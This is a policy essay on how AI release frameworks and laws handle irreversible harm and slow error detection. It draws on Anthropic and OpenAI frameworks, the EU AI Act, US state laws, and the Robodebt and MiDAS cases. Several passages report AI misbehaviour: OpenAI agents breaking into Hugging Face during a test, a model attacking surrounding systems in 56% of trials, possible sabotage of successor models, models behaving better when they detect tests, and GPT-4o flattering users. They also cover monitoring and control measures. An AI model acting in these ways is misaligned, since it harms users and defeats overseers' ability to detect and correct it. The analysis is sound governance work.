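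In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed mainly for flexibility. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for misuse, since an attacker can switch to a rival's model. It is less convincing for sabotage by Anthropic's own models inside the company, because a pause would reduce that risk even if no competitor paused.

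Some firm commitments to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of all its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold one back if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic (2026) adds in its notes on version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this isn't a gate because the company can choose not to pause.

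Anthropic's approval rules get stricter in one case, when it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other developers already create. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

### Dangerous abilities, not sectors

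These gates depend on what a model could help someone do, and rarely on who will use it or for what. Suppose the supplier of the welfare agency's software builds a new version on Astra. OpenAI tested whether Astra could attack computer networks, but its framework doesn't require testing whether the model wrongly refuses disabled claimants. Even thousands of wrong refusals would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

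This division of labour makes some sense, because a developer can't foresee every use of a general model and a welfare agency has no means of testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. But it also means that a developer's approval provides almost no evidence that the model is fit for a particular job.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a partial exception because it depends on how an organisation uses the model as well as on what the model can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in government.

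### What "instantaneous or irremediable" decides

OpenAI's framework mentions both speed and irreversibility, which makes it unusual among the rules covered so far. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
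- **Severe:** the harm would meet OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on the list.

A harm meets the fifth criterion if it is either instantaneous or irremediable, so the criterion excludes harms that are both slow and fixable. It does not cover how long a harm takes to detect. Suppose an AI system gradually corrupts a country's land records. The criterion would exclude this harm because it is slow and officials could restore the records from backups. But if nobody notices for ten years, the backups may be gone.

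A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked under OpenAI's framework, so irreversibility alone isn't enough. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a set of research categories, although the harm from a nuclear explosion is among the least reversible. It said the development of such weapons can't be fully studied outside a classified setting, which suggests the risk is hard to measure. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because the risks didn't fit the criteria. It didn't say which criteria they failed, but influence on public opinion is often slow and hard to measure.

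OpenAI uses the criterion that a harm be fast or permanent to choose which abilities to track and test, but not to set the requirements for release. The threshold for a tracked ability depends on what the model can do, and a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk whether the harm would be fast, permanent or both. A permanent harm doesn't require a longer test, a smaller first release or a lower threshold. The criterion can still have a large indirect effect on when OpenAI may release a model, because an untracked ability has no threshold that could delay release.

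### The EU code and OpenAI's second framework

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer can show that it meets these rules by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter lists features that can make a risk systemic, including harm that may arrive too quickly for anyone to respond and effects that may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

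Developers consider these features when they look for systemic risks beyond the four that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Speed and irreversibility help determine which risks get studied, as they do at OpenAI. The developer then releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria, which are usually capability tiers. The chapter doesn't require stricter tiers for irreversible risks. A signatory sends a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office around the time of release but doesn't have to wait for approval.

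In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the code and a new Californian law. It defines three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It does not contain the five criteria or any other test of whether harm is instantaneous or irremediable. The criteria remain in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach and continues to use.

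The new document also covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a sensible choice if influence campaigns are visible and slow enough to stop, but it would come too late if a campaign became apparent only after an election.

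The two documents also define harm differently. The newer one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older one's thousands of casualties. The phrase "single incident" fits an explosion better than a fault that costs a million people $1,000 each over several years.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can release a model in stages, for example to its own staff, then a few outside testers, then vetted customers, and finally the public. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 followed a similar pattern.

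Staging works because the model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can block an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. It can't do these things after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model privately, copy it and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies.

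Suppose a jailbreak gets 20 harmful requests a day past a model's safeguards. If the developer of a hosted model takes 10 days to notice and 2 more to block it, 240 requests succeed. If the weights are public, the developer can fix only the next version, so at the same rate 7,300 requests succeed in a year, and there may be no one who can count them.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. But the option to withdraw is valuable when the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is, because, as Arrow and Fisher argued, a reversible decision can be changed in light of new information. A developer that hosts a model for six months before publishing the weights can use what it learns in that time to decide whether to publish them or withdraw the model.

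None of the three frameworks sets such a waiting period. OpenAI's requires a stricter test, because its evaluations should reflect the access that attackers will have. It gives retraining the model as an example for cases where the weights will be public. Deciding to publish an existing model's weights can also trigger a new review. The EU code mentions initially withholding the weights as a possible form of staged access, but it sets no minimum time.

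In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model to allow more safety tests, although no rule required the delay. He explained that nobody can take weights back once they are out. Before releasing the model, gpt-oss-120b, that August, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The copy did not reach the High threshold. This test suited an irreversible release because it measured what others could later turn the model into.

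Stolen weights are as hard to recover as published ones, so all three frameworks include security measures against theft. OpenAI requires these measures at the High level while a model is in development.

### A break-in during a test

A release gate has no effect on what happens before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation was part of the first step of the process, measuring dangerous abilities, and nobody had yet decided on release.

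Testing for dangerous capabilities is itself risky because testers remove a model's refusals and give it tools to measure the most it can do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so the public version was better protected than the one in the laboratory.

OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs. It had not monitored every training or other run in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the incident, it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strongly and extended its monitoring. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

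The new controls include a rare time limit on alerts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects suspicious activity, whereas EU rules allow five seconds for an alert about a trading algorithm. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, in addition to any time before it was detected.

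OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to cut that cost, so an outsider judging the gate should ask what share of runs the monitoring still covers.

OpenAI also built a test from the incident. The test gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Even so, a result with no attempts can't show that the risk is zero. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

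### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than one for each release. Its policy links reversibility to detection, suggesting that a developer's case for safety could include evidence that its models can't carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed)" sabotage. For example, if a model plants a fault in the code for training its successor, engineers can usually remove the fault if they notice it, but otherwise the successor may inherit it and help to hide it.

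Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models. The distinction affects the evidence Anthropic presents, but the policy does not set different limits on use for the two kinds of threat.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, and METR's best guess was that this was right. But METR based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or training. It considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples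 left out of the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model's inability to do serious damage is a fragile basis for permitting its release. The next model may be capable of it, and the same evaluation methods might fail to reveal the change.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the automation of AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic's policy treats it as crossed if models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means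 making two years' progress in one, so models that normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July, a week before the date to which METR's finding applies. Under the July text, the threshold is not crossed if automation only offsets a slowdown from other causes. When a company keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have difficulty telling whether the gate has held, even though there are good reasons to correct an unclear threshold.

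METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data, which gives its findings more weight than a reading of the public text would. Its reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after 15 July, when the models were already in use. This was too late to stop that release, though the reviews could influence the next one. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and it also withholds important information from the public report. The company's own judgement therefore determines when the requirement applies, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

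### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three restrictions.

| Restriction | What it delays | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Initial training of the next model | After at least six weeks, in January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |
| Research wait | Use of each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable | After 14 days |

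*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the training delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

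Under the pause, release depends on a condition, at least in outline, but without a published pass mark for the filters, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has met the condition.

The 14-day wait is an experiment, but it adds a gate at a point that release rules often don't cover. It gives staff time to find faults in a model before it can influence its successors. After that, a fault may be much harder to remove. Two weeks is long enough to find faults that show up in daily testing, but testers have only a 37% chance of seeing a fault that they would encounter once every 30 days on average. Anthropic could improve those odds by testing more intensively, or by lengthening the wait for models with access to more sensitive systems.

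Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay. The delay is more useful if the company spends it fixing known weaknesses, because its value then depends less on how much it slows the field.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses that summer were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. A rule agreed in advance would also be easier to enforce when a competitor is about to release a better model. The case for discretion is that developers keep discovering risks their rules didn't anticipate, as OpenAI did in July. A framework can combine rules with discretion by setting minimum delays that leadership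 may extend but not shorten.

### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties, but none of them requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

| State | Main duties for large frontier developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
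| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

All three also require reports of serious safety incidents. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in a state law.

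Under California's law, a developer can also face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework. A promise that a company could once quietly drop is therefore legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework. The drawback is that the company, which writes the framework, has a reason to keep its promises vague, since specific ones create more legal risk.

OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under Californian law, but the five criteria are in its other framework. OpenAI could therefore probably stop considering whether a harm is irremediable without breaching the framework that California can enforce. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in only some cases, mainly where a model might get around human oversight.

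Starting in 2028, an Illinois auditor will be able to examine a developer's practices, but an annual audit can take months to find a fault. If the auditor visits every January and the developer stops monitoring its test environments in February, the auditor may not find out for 11 months. The developer could release several models in that time, and it could not recall any whose weights it had published.

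## Reporting, withdrawal and repair after release

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are one way to discover faults after release. Most laws rely instead on the companies and agencies that supply or use a system to notice errors and report them. The reporting deadlines in these laws run from the day somebody learns of an incident, so an unnoticed error can last for years without anyone missing a deadline.

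### From an error to its repair

Suppose the welfare agency changes its application form, and the software starts to misread one answer and refuse disabled claimants. The table shows how the EU's AI Act would apply to that error.

| Step | Duty under the Act | Who bears it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error occurs | Record events and keep the logs | Provider builds the logging; both keep the logs they control | Keep for at least six months |
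| Someone notices | Monitor the system | Provider and deployer | None |
| Someone reports it | Tell the authority about a serious incident | Provider, once it or the deployer knows | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| The system stops | Suspend use; correct, disable, withdraw or recall | Deployer suspends; provider does the rest | "Without undue delay" or "immediately" |
| Someone finds the people affected | No express duty | Nobody | None |
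| Staff correct the decisions | Explain a decision to a person who asks | Deployer | None |
| Someone repairs the losses | Left to other laws | Depends on those laws | Depends on those laws |

The later steps depend on the logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It lists minimum contents for logs of remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result, but has no such list for benefits software. A log of error messages and daily totals might satisfy a lenient authority, but the agency could not use it to identify the claimants it had wrongly refused. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty to keep logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the deployer's.

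Noticing the error depends mainly on post-market monitoring, the organised collection of evidence about a system's performance after release. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to follow a written plan and collect data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life. One purpose, stated in the Commission's *Recital 155*, is to take corrective action "in a timely manner". But *Article 72* does not specify how often providers must check for faults or how quickly they must find them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, and could use them to ask providers for a detection target.

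The provider also depends on others for data about errors. A claimant who thinks a refusal is wrong appeals to the agency, not to the provider. If the agency reverses 40 refusals on appeal and doesn't tell the provider about any of them, the provider's records will still list all 40 as ordinary decisions.

### When an error becomes a serious incident

Only a "serious incident" triggers the reporting deadline. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for seriousness as vague.

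The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity and a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Software that systematically refuses disabled claimants would probably qualify, but software that refuses 100 claimants a day at random probably would not, even if some of them lost their homes, unless someone could show serious harm to health.

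The Commission uses this filter because authorities could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that need no action, but it may mean that regulators never learn of common, scattered errors.

A serious disruption counts as a reportable infrastructure failure only if it is also irreversible, and the provider then has two days to report it, the shortest deadline. The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or corrupts patient data or civil registries that nobody can reliably restore. Losing a substation that would take years to replace also qualifies, so "irreversible" here includes damage that people can eventually undo. The European Commission wants an initial report even if the provider doesn't yet know whether the disruption is irreversible.

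This deadline is one of the few in AI law that depend on reversibility, but it may rarely apply. The draft notes that operators of power, water and transport systems already report major incidents under other EU laws, which require a first warning within 24 hours. So for AI used in those systems, the draft limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights.

### The reporting deadlines

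California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target dangers from frontier models, such as a model escaping its developer's control, so neither would require a report about faulty benefits software.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Irreversible infrastructure disruption, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware |
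| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers it |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer learns of it |

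A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between its system and the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first.

A deployer who finds a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, so an agency isn't left waiting for a supplier that has gone out of business.

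artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the European reporting duty. The amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duty covers little.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a reporting template for them in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

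Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The incidents did not involve products that an authority could withdraw from shops, so the case will test whether reporting rules written for releases work for laboratory accidents.

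#### How much a deadline can save

None of these reporting deadlines limits how long detection can take. If the agency's 100 daily errors count as a serious incident but go undetected for 200 days, all 20,000 occur before any reporting period begins.

If everyone uses all the time available and the software keeps running, the supplier reports 15 days after the agency finds out. The authority must then take appropriate measures within another seven days. If it orders a correction, the supplier can have up to 15 working days (three weeks) to make it. These periods add up to 43 days, in which the software makes 4,300 more errors. The authority also needs time to evaluate the system, and the Act sets no limit on how long that can take.

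In this example, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 would prevent 1,200 errors, while halving the detection time would prevent 10,000. Fast reports are still valuable when other agencies use the same software, because a warning from the first agency to report can help the others detect the problem sooner.

### Stopping the system and finding the people

In practice the agency should stop the software much sooner than day 43, because deployers must suspend a risky system. The European Commission's *Article 20* also requires a provider that suspects its system breaches the Act to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately, and to inform deployers. Because this duty depends on a breach, a provider could argue that a harmful system with its paperwork in order needs no correction.

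If the provider does too little, the European Commission's *Article 79* lets the national authority order a correction, withdrawal or recall. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can restrict or ban the system. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. The European Parliament and Council also let it fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company ignores an order. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data, which could keep logs from being lost if someone reports a problem within six months.

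A quick repair can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. The provider does not have to wait for permission to make such changes. Switching the software off leaves it intact for investigators.

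Withdrawing the software does not help claimants who have already been refused. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the agency to explain the software's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. The explanation may help someone win an appeal, but the article gives no right to a corrected decision or compensation. It also helps only those who ask, since these articles do not require the agency to search its files for other affected claimants.

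The original recitals leave compensation to other laws. The successor to the main EU law on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates for death, injury and damaged property, but not for a purely financial loss such as an unpaid benefit. For that loss, the claimant would have to rely on national law, and the outcome may depend on whether an appeal deadline has passed.

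### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI quickly reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and published two accounts of the episode in 2025. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

By Sunday, user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was complete about five days after the first release.

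Before release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The company's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the earlier version and ran every copy of the model itself. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled them. The fault was also easy to see, and users posted examples publicly within hours.

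About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Nobody knows how many followed advice the model gave in the days before the rollback. OpenAI's accounts describe restoring the model but don't mention contacting the people who had received that advice. If someone stopped taking a medicine because the model praised the idea, the rollback did not undo that decision.

### Four years of Robodebt

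Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded that people repay welfare debts they did not owe. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

The government had annual income figures from the tax office, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that people had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat the student as having hidden that much income in every fortnight on benefits and demand money back.

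The student then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. Before the scheme, officials had gathered such evidence themselves.

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that this use of averages did not comply with the law. The scheme started on a smaller scale in 2015 and went fully online in 2016. By early 2017, newspapers were carrying many reports of false debts, and a tribunal member had ruled that an averaged figure could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman, who was investigating complaints at the time.

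In September 2019 the government's top legal adviser, the solicitor-general, concluded that the debts were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November, almost five years after the first legal warning.

Repayment took longer still. The government announced refunds in May 2020 and began paying them in July. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the royal commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

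The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts. No refund could undo those deaths, and money was a poor remedy for years of fear or for a person's decision never to claim a benefit again.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan launched MiDAS, an automated unemployment system, in October 2013. It searched for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records and, in many cases, decided without human review that the claimant had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole period when they had worked for only part of it.

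MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they did not answer within about 10 days, the system could treat them as guilty. Claimants then owed the disputed benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $2,000 dispute could leave someone owing $10,000 before interest. The state took money from wages and tax refunds.

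People generally had 30 days to appeal. Someone who first learned of the finding when a tax refund disappeared might already have missed the deadline for an ordinary appeal. The long delay in detecting the error made it harder to undo, even though the software had taken no further action.

Claimants were suing in federal court by April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone that August, after 22 months. It then reviewed 22,427 of those findings and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review, finished in 2017, found that 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The groups contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure the benefit of human review, but staff involvement had not made the findings reliable.

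By August 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million. People who sued for further losses waited until July 2022 for the state supreme court to rule that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state settled that October for $20 million, nine years after the system's launch. Some claimants had filed for bankruptcy by then, and a refund does not restore a credit record damaged or a job lost because of a fraud finding.

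| | GPT-4o update | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 24 April 2025 | 2015; fully online in 2016 | October 2013 |
| Early warning | Testers, before release | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Lawsuit, by April 2015 |
| Halt | 28–29 April 2025 | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Repayment | None | From July 2020 | By 2017; settlement in 2022 |
| People | About 500 million weekly users | About 433,000 wrongly charged | More than 40,000 wrongly accused |

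### Simple automation, same delay

Robodebt and MiDAS were simple automation, so neither is evidence about how often machine learning makes mistakes. Robodebt's central fault was a basic division calculation, and MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan came from fixed rules about mismatched records and missed deadlines.

The EU's AI Act might not cover such systems either. Under its original recitals, an AI system must be able to infer, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A European system like Robodebt could therefore fall outside every duty in the table of seven steps, while Canada's directive would cover it because it includes systems that use simple rules.

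The lesson about delay still applies to AI because the type of software did not cause the delay. The agencies put the burden of finding errors on people who lacked the records, time or money to do it. Each false debt looked like a private dispute, and a claimant who gave up left no sign that anything was wrong. Officials also had a reason not to look for errors, since the Australian government had counted on the scheme to save more than A$1 billion.

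Machine learning could make these delays longer. A lawyer could show a tribunal that dividing by 26 gave the wrong answer for a particular client, but it is much harder to show why a model with thousands of inputs scored that client as a likely fraud.

Robodebt also complicates the idea of detection time, because people with the power to stop the scheme had heard before it began that it was probably unlawful. A law requiring officials to detect errors within a week would have changed little unless it also required them to act on what they found. Eight weeks passed between the solicitor-general's advice and the halt, more than ten times as long as OpenAI took to notice, stop and reverse its update.

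### Does permission depend on speed?

The EU's AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Canada's directive all let a system keep operating without proof that its operators find or correct errors within a set time. An authority can withdraw a system after a bad incident, but it does not have to narrow the system's permission when operators start taking 100 days to detect errors instead of 10. American vehicle recalls create a public record of when defects were discovered and repaired, but California's permits don't depend on those dates either.

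The closest thing to such a rule applies to Michigan's unemployment agency itself. Under federal standards, states should decide 60% of first appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45. The US Labor Department publishes the results and can demand improvements, so correction time is measured and failure has some consequence. But the time is counted from the appeal, so the figures leave out wrong fraud findings that nobody contests. The standards also don't affect whether the state may use a particular computer system.

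The most serious practical reason for regulators to hesitate over a stricter measure is under-reporting. Suppose an agency makes 100 errors and finds 40 of them, after 5 days on average. It then hires auditors, who find 30 more, after 300 days on average. The agency's measured detection time rises from 5 days to 131, although it has become better at finding errors. If its permission depended on that average, the agency would have a reason not to hire the auditors.

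Measured detection times can make new systems look better monitored than they are. Software that has run for 90 days cannot have a measured detection time above 90 days, however badly its operators monitor it. The errors that take longest to detect appear in the figures only after the period when a regulator most needs that information.

The dates can be hard to establish. A misread form has a clear date, but a diagnosis may become wrong gradually, and an agency could dispute whether a decision was an error until a court rules. Michigan's agency would have reported few errors in 2014 because it still believed its fraud findings were right. Rare but severe errors also produce too few dates for a stable average. With three incidents in a year, one slow discovery could triple that average.

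Liability also discourages companies from reporting errors or even looking for them, because any error they record can become evidence in a lawsuit. Fines for late reporting do little to counter this, since a company has nothing to report if it hasn't looked for errors.

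## Designing a gate around detection time and reversibility

No major AI law narrows what a system is permitted to do when its operators start taking longer to find errors, but European law has long allowed some other products to be approved in stages. Developers of genetically modified organisms must run field trials before they can sell a product, and makers of some medicines can sell them while they finish collecting evidence.

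### Field trials before the market

*Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) covers releases of genetically modified organisms, such as crops, into the environment. Its preamble warns that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, with effects that may be irreversible. It therefore says developers should reduce containment and increase scale "gradually, step by step", and only if the results of earlier steps justify the next one.

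In the original text, a developer passes three checks after leaving the laboratory.

1. **Field trial.** The developer submits a risk assessment, a monitoring plan, and plans for remediation and emergencies. The national authority has 90 days to answer, not counting some pauses, and the developer can't start without its written consent. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, by contrast, an authority's silence can count as approval.
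2. **Sale.** The application must include the results of earlier releases. Consent lasts at most ten years and can restrict the product to certain areas or uses. Other member states and the Commission have 60 days to object.
3. **Renewal.** At least nine months before the consent expires, the developer reports what its monitoring found. Authorities can then change the conditions or take the product off the market.

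If new information about risks emerges at any stage, the developer must immediately take protective measures and tell the authority.

The directive gives authorities a good order of steps but few numerical limits. Its main articles set no maximum size for a first trial, no minimum length and no pass mark. The last step can also be very large, because consent to sell normally applies throughout the EU.

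### Medicines sold before the evidence is complete

A conditional marketing authorisation lets a company sell a medicine before it has the usual clinical evidence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), the medicine must be for a serious or rare disease or a public health emergency, and it must meet four conditions:

- Its benefits outweigh its risks on the existing data.
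- The company is likely to be able to supply the missing data.
- The medicine meets an unmet medical need.
- The benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of not yet having the data.

Under the fourth condition, regulators compare acting now with waiting to learn more, as in Arrow and Fisher's model. The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company reports its progress on the studies it promised, which have published deadlines. Once the studies are complete, the company can receive an ordinary authorisation.

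If the company applies for renewal on time, the authorisation remains valid until the Commission decides, so a slow decision leaves the medicine on sale after the authorisation's original expiry date.

These authorisations have become more common. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* reports that the EU had granted 89 by the end of 2023, 42 of them in the previous four years. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that a new pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most of it applies from December 2028. A draft from the negotiations kept yearly renewal for the first three years and then allowed renewal every two years.

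#### How often the promised evidence came late

The European Medicines Agency's review of the first ten years was fairly favourable. About 70% of the promised studies and other follow-up duties needed no extension, according to BioPharm International, and regulators had not revoked or suspended any of the 30 authorisations. The lack of revocations and suspensions could mean that the medicines were good or that regulators were reluctant to remove them.

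Independent studies of cancer drugs found more delay. *Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014* (Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues, 2022) followed 200 requirements for 45 drugs. After at least five years, companies had completed 60% of the requirements, 10% were not yet due or had no deadline, and 30% were late. The 60% may be too high, because the researchers counted a requirement as complete if it had disappeared from the official list. Of the 30 drugs with unfinished requirements, 24 had received permanent authorisation anyway.

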